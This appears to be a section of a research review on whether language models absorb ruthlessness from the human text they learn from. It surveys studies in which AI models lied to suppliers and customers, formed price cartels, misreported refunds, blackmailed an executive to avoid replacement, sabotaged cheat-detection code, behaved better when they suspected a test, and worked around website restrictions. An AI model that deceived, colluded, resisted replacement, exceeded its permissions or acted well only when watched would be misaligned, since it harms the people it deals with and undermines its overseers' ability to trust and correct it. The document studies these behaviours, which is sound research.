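These calculations treat the record as a list of what people did. But language models learn mostly from writing, and much of the writing about ruthless people is by other people.

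A report of a fraud trial may give a few lines to the defendant's words and pages to the victims, the lawyers and the judge. A model trained on this report learns how the fraud worked, but most of the words it learns to predict come from people who condemn it. This should make a default assistant more restrained than the defendant, because a helpful adviser sounds more like the people condemning the fraud. When a user asks the model to play a ruthless executive, the same training probably makes it less restrained, since court files describe in detail what such executives did.

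Learning from executives' public statements should also make a model more restrained than the executives themselves. In 1954, Philip Morris and other tobacco companies published an advertisement that called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business." A US court found in 2006 that the companies had been conspiring to deceive the public about smoking. A model that learned only from such advertisements would write like a responsible company. But it could also learn to write reassuring statements whether or not they are true, because an honest statement and a false one can look the same. It is unclear how much executives' words and conduct differ in general.

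A writer's description of someone can influence an AI as much as the person's quoted words. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot on stories in which people gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hinted, through their body language, at how they felt about the work. When the researchers then had the chatbot choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support tasks, it chose spreadsheets 66% of the time if the people in the stories had seemed to enjoy the work, 16% if they had seemed to dislike it, and 43% if the stories were neutral. If the same is true of ambition or contempt, a biography could pass these on even if its subject is polite in every quotation.

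Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that models draw on different parts of human text in different situations. Most writing about ordinary life is cooperative, so models cooperate by default. But treaties, debt negotiations and trade disputes include many cases in which a strong party dictated terms to a weak one. Sornette and colleagues expect models to draw on these cases when the stakes are high and one side has much more power than the other. They think training on human feedback makes coercion less likely without removing it. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the earlier point that an accurate imitator would behave differently once it had power.

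Training on internal emails, recorded calls and computer activity logs would remove much of the restraint that models learn from public text. These records show how an executive behaves in private, without a judge's or journalist's opinion of it. If developers use more of them to teach models office work, the models' behavior will move away from how people appear in published text and toward how they act at work.

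### Copying competence without character

Whether a developer can keep the skill and drop the ruthlessness depends on what the ruthlessness contributed to the results. In some jobs it makes results worse. Among the German middle managers, meanness in a powerful leader was associated with worse team performance. In such jobs, filtering demonstrators by success would reduce the share of ruthless ones, but only if the measure of success includes the damage they do. Supervisors' ratings don't capture the harm that Machiavellian managers do to their subordinates, so filtering by those ratings would leave the share of such managers about the same.

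In other cases ruthlessness merely accompanies the useful trait. If extraversion is what makes narcissists emerge as leaders, a developer could look for extraverts who aren't narcissists and lose nothing. But a model may not separate the two traits by itself. According to Marks and colleagues, training a model on some action makes it more like the kind of person who would take that action. They use this to explain why models trained to write insecure code, with no reason given for wanting it, have also expressed a wish to harm people.

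Suppose that 60% of ruthless negotiators and 30% of others open with an extreme offer, and that a model initially assigns a 2% probability to its own character being ruthless. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, each extreme offer that a developer trains it to make doubles the odds that its character is ruthless. Five independent examples would raise the probability to about 40%, even though an extreme offer harms nobody. This figure is only an illustration, because Marks and colleagues think that real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this strictly.

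By the same calculation, one possible remedy is to pair each extreme offer with an honest answer about a defect in the goods. Suppose 40% of ruthless negotiators would give that answer, compared with 90% of others. Each pair of examples then multiplies the odds of a ruthless character by 2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. The model still learns to bargain hard, but training makes a ruthless character slightly less likely.

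Context can also change what an action suggests about character. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, training models on insecure code stopped making them broadly harmful when developers changed the training prompts to ask for such code explicitly. A developer could likewise present a bluff as part of a poker game.

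Neither method helps when the ruthless act itself produces the result. The gain from a backdated stock option comes entirely from the false date, so there is no skill to keep. In the sales example, a system that never lied would close 20% of its deals, slightly fewer than the salesman's 21%. But a competitor might build a system that always lied, which would close 30%.

### Choosing demonstrators and filtering data

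A developer could screen successful people for integrity before copying them. But if background checks catch only a third of the ruthless ones, the same fraction as for corporate fraud, the ruthless share would fall from 36% to 27%. If they catch two-thirds, it would fall to 16%.

Even a few bad examples can affect a model's behavior. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, 100 of 6,000 training stories showed a helpful person who was insulted and then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite, so a developer who tested it only with polite users would have missed this behavior.

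Every insulted helper in the 100 stories took revenge, however, and none of the other stories involved an insult, so the model had no examples of people who put up with one. The record of real executives includes people who were provoked and behaved well, so a few vengeful ones should have less influence.

The researchers also tested which people a model copies most. They trained a model on stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. The model later showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. In another experiment, the characters differed only in whether the story linked them to an elite university such as Yale or to a less prestigious one. The model showed the elite characters' habit at a rate of 49.6% and the other characters' habit at a rate of 21.7%.

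The habits in these two experiments were harmless, such as bringing up bees or otters, and the universities' names appeared far more often than they would in a normal story. If the pattern also holds for ruthlessness, a charming, well-educated executive with a hidden ruthless streak would pass on more of it than an obvious bully. The executive is also more likely to get through a background check.

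Instead of choosing which people to imitate, developers can remove harmful text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) compared this with adding a good character to the data, using several versions of a small language model. One version learned nothing from the 5.5% of the text a classifier had rated harmful. Other versions kept this text, and the researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of all documents. In these comments, an AI character judged what it had just read by a set of written principles.

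Models that saw the comments throughout pretraining followed the principles better and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Neither filtering alone nor adding the comments only at the end of pretraining improved those choices, though adding them at the end was enough to make the models harder to trick into answering harmful requests. In the dilemmas, models that saw the comments throughout did better than those that saw them only at the end, by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 at 3 billion, though the larger model had also trained on five times as much text.

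These models are very small by current standards, and the dilemmas tested which of two options a model preferred, not how it behaved over a long task. The benefits also shrank when later training didn't match the character in the comments. A filter for harmful text can also miss the traits of successful people, because an admiring biography of a ruthless founder may contain nothing that a classifier would rate as harmful.

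### Training toward a described character

Developers can also describe the character they want instead of finding a person who has it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, using the example of a person with "good personal values while also being extremely good at their job." According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the document also compares Claude to a building contractor who follows the client's wishes but refuses to break safety codes, which are side constraints in the terms used here.

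In Claude's constitution, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, because it has found that narrow training can change a model's whole character. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't benefit the user, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. A model trained to copy a company's defensive legal letters could presumably learn the same thing. Marks and colleagues hope the constitution will give models a new type of character to draw on, and they also recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

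The document acknowledges that this could fail. It says Claude should put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment, because imperfect training could leave it with harmful values that people need to find and correct. This priority is meant to stop Claude from resisting correction even if it has picked up an executive's desire for power.

Describing a character works only as well as the training that follows, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the document. Lu and colleagues found that models are only loosely held to their usual character, and a model that drifts away from that character may also lose its scruples. There are also few recorded examples of secret restraint, so a model would have to extrapolate how the ethical professional would behave with great power.

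### Whether safety needs human-like motives

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI could be safe without a good human character. Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic at the time and later became a lead author of the constitution, thinks the most important motive is to reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. This motive applies to actions, not long-term outcomes, so it works like a side constraint. It could come from strange drives that no human has, as long as it holds in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

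If he is right, the people an AI imitates don't need to be as restrained as Washington or Mandela. An AI could inherit a founder's ambition and still be safe if it reliably refused to lie or seize control in pursuit of it. Ruthlessness would therefore be more worrying than ambition, because a ruthless AI wouldn't refuse to do these things.

Carlsmith admits that an AI with long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its constraints don't cover, or pretend to share its developers' aims during training. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in a new situation. He therefore calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in AIs that are smarter than humans.

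He also observes that AI systems that have sought power or deceived people so far have mostly done so for goals people can recognize, such as finishing a task. Marks and colleagues likewise expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits like ambition, paranoia and resentment. So it still matters which people current systems imitate.

### What training on rewards adds

Steven Byrnes thinks the choice of demonstrators will matter less as AI becomes more powerful. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he calls algorithms that search for ways to maximize an objective "ruthless-ifiers." They turn the idea that lying is bad into the idea that getting caught lying is bad. If the objective is to make a person happy, such an algorithm may drug the person.

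Russo's work helps show how rewards could override a careful choice of demonstrators. After a system has learned from its successes, a developer can let it make new attempts and train it again on the successful ones. Russo shows that if the developer collects new attempts after every small update, this process is the same as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method.

In the sales example, each full round multiplies the odds of lying by 1.5. The table shows how many rounds it takes before the system lies more often than not.

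| Lies at the start | Rounds until lies are the majority |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 18 |

Using demonstrators who lie a tenth as often delays the result by only six rounds. A system that never lied would stay honest, because the filter can't select something that never happens, but a model trained on human text will nearly always have some small probability of lying.

The result depends on lies succeeding more often than honest attempts. If a careful reviewer catches enough lies to reverse that, the same process makes lying rarer each round. Byrnes would expect the system to keep lying where the reviewer can't catch it, like the robot in his earlier example, which would break rules when unobserved.

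Byrnes thinks that imitating people keeps today's language models from being ruthless but also limits what they can do. He imagines sealing millions of models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences and industries as humans did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection would have to depend on results, and that it would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people.

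A commenter replied that humans also invent things by pursuing results, and that social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. An AI that began by imitating people might keep something like those instincts while it learned. Byrnes agrees that evolution made humans an exception but says nobody yet knows how to do the same for an AI. The commenter also suspected that developers would probably make such systems ruthless by accident.

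The same commenter pointed out that language models are increasingly trained with rewards. If those rewards already produce much of the models' ability, Byrnes's warning applies to current systems more than he acknowledges, and we can rely less on the character of the people they imitated to protect us.

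## What language models do in the role of executives and leaders

Byrnes and his commenter disagree about how much of a model's behavior comes from imitating people and how much from rewards. In several experiments, researchers gave a language model a successful person's job and recorded what it did, but most of these experiments don't establish why. Suppose a model running a shop invents a low quote from a rival supplier to get a discount. It may be imitating human buyers, many of whom do this. It may have been told to make as much money as possible and worked out that a lie would help. Or its developers may have trained it with rewards that it could earn by cheating.

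To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of people | The role in the prompt, or the people in the training data | Conduct changes to match those people |
| Instruction to win | The goal in the prompt, or the limits on pursuing it | Misconduct falls when the goal is softer or the limits are explicit |
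| Reward training | Whether the model has had this training | Misconduct appears or grows only afterward |

Giving a base model the same job would help show what imitation alone produces, because a base model is the closest thing to a pure imitator.

### A year running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has published the most results on models in business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, but each gets its own score.

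The prompt describes the model as "an autonomous AI agent" that will be "judged solely on your bank account balance." That is a strong instruction to win, but the model isn't told to act like a tycoon. The job is also closer to running a corner shop than a large company.

Claude Opus 4.6 drew attention to the test in early 2026. BusinessDay reports that the model was told to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance and made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, tried to coordinate prices with competitors, and deceived suppliers about its past purchases.

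Newer models earn more, and their conduct varies widely. The balances in the table come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the leaderboard, and the conduct is as reported in the company's posts.

| Model | Average final balance, running alone | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
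| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and never agreed to collude |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers by that standard. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. In another, it cited to a new supplier a discount that its own supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched it.

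That lie made money, but Astra, the most profitable model, told none, so a top score in this game doesn't require lying. Astra may have been capable enough to succeed without it. A year with Astra cost $810 in computing fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, so an honest approach could be less attractive to someone with a smaller budget.

Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5, but this doesn't show that scruples reduce earnings. The scores come from runs without rival models, where there was nobody to form a cartel with. The margin of error on Opus 5's average, $2,094, is also larger than the gap between the two models' scores.

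### Cartels, refunds and fear of punishment

The Arena shows how models treat one another when cheating is profitable. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which every model bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

The Arena's customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so this move was very profitable. Suppose three sellers share 300 customers equally at $2.15. Each makes 65 cents on each of 100 bottles, or $65. A seller who charges $2.14 makes one cent less per bottle but can sell to all 300 customers, for a profit of $192. A model might have learned this trick from human price wars, but it could also work it out from the prices alone.

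TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If Sol's total also covers six games, it refunded about $109 a game, very little for a business that makes thousands of dollars.

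The models could report bad behavior to management, but every report got the same automatic reply saying that management might or might not act on it, and management never did. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. It behaved much like the executives who kept backdating options where the reporting rule wasn't enforced.

The reasons models give for behaving well have also changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, although the model did fix prices. When it declined to collude, it usually seemed worried about consequences, such as breaking the simulation's rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." If these stated reasons drove the models' choices, Sonnet 4.5 was showing restraint, while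 Opus 4.8 was responding to an external constraint. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its behavior.

Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, mostly because it was bad at the job. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine nearly empty. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, perhaps partly because it didn't lie to suppliers.

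Its successor, Claude Fable 5, went back to deception without getting better results. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is power-seeking on a small scale. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other models, but Andon Labs found that a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

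Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization." But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct, not on how much harm it would do.

### What the business tests reveal about causes

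Andon Labs attributes the misconduct to training environments that reward it. The company didn't test this, since it can't inspect or repeat the training, but its results fit that explanation better than the other two. All the models get essentially the same instruction to make money, and they have presumably learned from much the same human text. Yet Astra never lied, while Opus 5 joined a cartel in every Arena game. The shared instruction and text can't explain that difference, which leaves the later training that each developer gives its models.

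The shared causes could still be necessary. Without an instruction to maximize profit, Opus 5 might never have pursued a cartel, and without human text it wouldn't have learned what one was. Andon Labs would have to run the same model with a softer goal to find out. It could also try a base model, although that might not stay on task through thousands of messages.

Anthropic's 2025 *Project Vend* experiment shows that telling a model to make money isn't enough to make it ruthless. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real, small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to "generate profits" and avoid bankruptcy. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods, and it lost money. This was a weaker model dealing with friendly customers, so we can't tell whether it was kind or just easy to fool.

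A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also uses real businesses. Models come up with their own companies and compete for profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, because it spent the least. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. Because the least active model won, this contest can't show whether ruthlessness increases profit.

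### A chief executive tempted by customers' money

In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Claudia Biancotti and other economists at the Bank of Italy varied the situation more systematically. They asked nine language models to play the chief executive of a financial company that couldn't pay its debts and to decide whether to use customers' assets without permission. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for doing this with customers' deposits at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

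The economists started with a basic version of the prompt and changed details such as the executive's attitude to risk, the profit he could expect and how strictly the industry was regulated. In the basic version, the models differed greatly in how often they misused the money. Most of the changes had the effects that economic theory predicts. For example, misuse was less likely when the executive was cautious or regulation was strict, and more likely when the expected profit was higher.

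All nine models played the same role, so being a chief executive can't alone have determined what they did. They responded to regulation much as companies did when they manipulated fewer option grants under the reporting rule. But a system that only weighed the profit against the chance of punishment would respond the same way. A better test of imitation would keep the money and the risks fixed and change only the executive, for instance from a founder with a history of fraud to one known for repaying investors. All nine models are long out of date.

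### National leaders in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games simulating international crises. On each turn, a leader announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

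The model was otherwise the same, so the effect of the deadline shows that the rules of the game matter, but it doesn't show where the readiness to use nuclear weapons came from. Human leaders have not used these weapons in war since 1945, so the models imitated presidents poorly. They may have been better at imitating people who write thrillers and play war games.

In an older study that did include a base model, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models control eight fictional nations. All five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts. The base version of GPT-4 was the most violent and unpredictable, and it once justified a nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." The finished version of GPT-4 was much calmer.

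In this case, training after the imitation stage made the model safer, contrary to the idea that imitation is safe and later training makes models ruthless. But base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so this one may have been continuing the prompt as fiction without weighing the consequences.

Unlike the other studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. In it, 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models played the same crisis. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the discussion. Even telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

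The models told to play sociopaths didn't act like sociopaths, contrary to what a simple version of the reply predicts. This suggests that they weren't drawing much on what they had learned about such people. Lu and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that models asked to play a role close to their usual one, such as a lawyer, often kept describing themselves as AI systems while offering a lawyer's services. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity away from its usual character, it became more likely to take on the role fully. So a test that tells a model it is a chief executive may mostly measure how the ordinary assistant behaves when given that title.

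### Text adventures and Diplomacy

Two older systems separate imitation from the pursuit of reward more clearly than most recent tests do. One is the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which Pan describes again in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026). It consists of text adventures in which the player chooses actions from a list and earns points for reaching goals. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 572,322 scenes for gains in power and for harms such as killing and deception.

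In story-based games, an agent trained to earn as many points as possible behaved less morally than one that chose its actions at random, and it was less averse to power. It was rewarded for earning points, not for imitating people, so reward can produce such behavior without a ruthless person to copy. But people wrote the stories and decided which goals earned points, and some of those goals required immoral acts. In one game, the player earned an achievement for killing a character called Renfrew. A language model recognized this but passed up the achievement because its prompt told it to behave ethically.

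Pan also studied models that were given the results of their actions but no further training. GPT-4 wrote posts for Twitter and revised them over several rounds of feedback. The posts became more engaging and more toxic, even when the prompt told GPT-4 to avoid toxicity. Competition among four such agents increased both engagement and toxicity. While in use, a model can therefore drift toward whatever behavior succeeds, which is another reason not to assume that a bad act came from its training data.

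Meta's CICERO, published in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Its language model learned from messages in about 40,000 games that people had played online. Its planning system chose moves by maximizing, roughly,

expected success − λ × distance from how people would play

where λ sets the weight on imitation. When λ is very large, the system plays like the people in its data, and when λ is zero, it plays only to win. In 40 games against people, CICERO scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

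Meta designed CICERO to be largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues found that it planned deceptions. Playing as France in the game Diplomacy, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend it there. A later study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that CICERO won mainly through strategy and was worse than people at deceiving and persuading. This suggests that copying skilled players did not give CICERO their full talent for betrayal.

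CICERO's formula also suggests a cleaner experiment than any of the business tests. Researchers could vary λ and count broken promises. If the count is highest when λ is large, CICERO breaks promises mainly because it imitates human players, and if it is highest when λ is near zero, CICERO does so mainly because it is trying to win.

### Whether one bad habit brings others with it

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can test more directly whether traits occur together, because researchers choose the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original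 model and a model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) found misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after such training. Financial advice is the closest of these examples to an executive's work, though someone who recklessly endangers clients' savings isn't a model of success. None of these studies trained a model on people who were both very good at their jobs and ruthless, which is the case that matters for the reply.

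In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature that became more active when the bad training made models misaligned. Increasing its activity could make a model misbehave. In ordinary text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the models seem to have generalized by using something they had learned from people's writing about villains. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to reverse the misalignment.

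Rewards can start the same process. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive and to cooperate with attackers. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

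When researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misconduct on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain why misconduct spread to other tasks. As with insecure code, context also mattered, which makes it hard to attribute fixed shares of the misconduct to imitation and reward. In this experiment, the model learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, and associations it had probably learned from human text determined what other behavior came with the cheating.

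The clearest way to test whether a language model imitates its training text is to change that text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones increased them. These differences must have come from the training text. But the documents were about AIs, which an assistant may imitate more than it imitates human executives. The model was also small, and the test measured its answers to questions, not how it would run a company.

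### When the model suspects a test

Sornette and colleagues argue that language models learn coercion from human text, and they use this to explain why models blackmail people. They place blackmail on a continuum with ultimatums and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. They have in mind experiments like Anthropic's from 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 managed a company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, it threatened to expose him 96% of the time.

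Human records describe many people who used such leverage and many who refused to, so this explanation would fit whether or not a model resorted to blackmail. To test it, someone would have to predict how often a model should do so, for example by measuring how often people do in the same position.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model used blackmail in 55% of the cases where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 7% of the cases where it concluded that the scenario was a test. The experimenters didn't control which conclusion it reached, so something else could explain part of the difference.

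More recent evidence comes from programming tasks that a model can complete by cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of one such task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57% to 53%. The results cover only one task, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that newer models may behave better because they think someone is checking.

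cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a similar problem in Anthropic's own checks. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The corresponding figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behavior look better or worse.

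A model that believes it is in a simulation can become less scrupulous or more cautious. Fable 5 became less scrupulous, and considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway." Fable 5.2 became overcautious, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on its year with the vending machine. It remembered details from the paper describing the test, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It placed only small orders, which ruled out wholesale prices, and finished 12th. A founder who learned that his company was imaginary would probably behave differently too, so we may learn little from these tests about how a model would run a real company.

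### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Working around a restriction is rule-bending, but it isn't in itself power-seeking or ruthless, so the incidents match only one of the three traits that the reply attributes to successful people.

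People who get things done also find ways around obstacles, and Claude may have learned to do the same from them. But rewards for finished tasks would encourage the same behavior, because a model that stops at a restriction usually doesn't finish. An instruction to complete the task could also have contributed, especially if nobody had said what to do when a site refused access. We can't tell from the incidents alone which explanation is right. Anthropic could investigate by repeating the tasks on sealed copies of the websites, using versions of Claude from before and after reward training, with and without an explicit instruction to stop at restrictions.

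OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI normally uses, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models learned from large amounts of human writing, including plenty about people who ignore limits. If Astra didn't simply recognize the test, a developer can remove most of this habit without giving up human writing as training data. But OpenAI changed both pretraining and later training between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.
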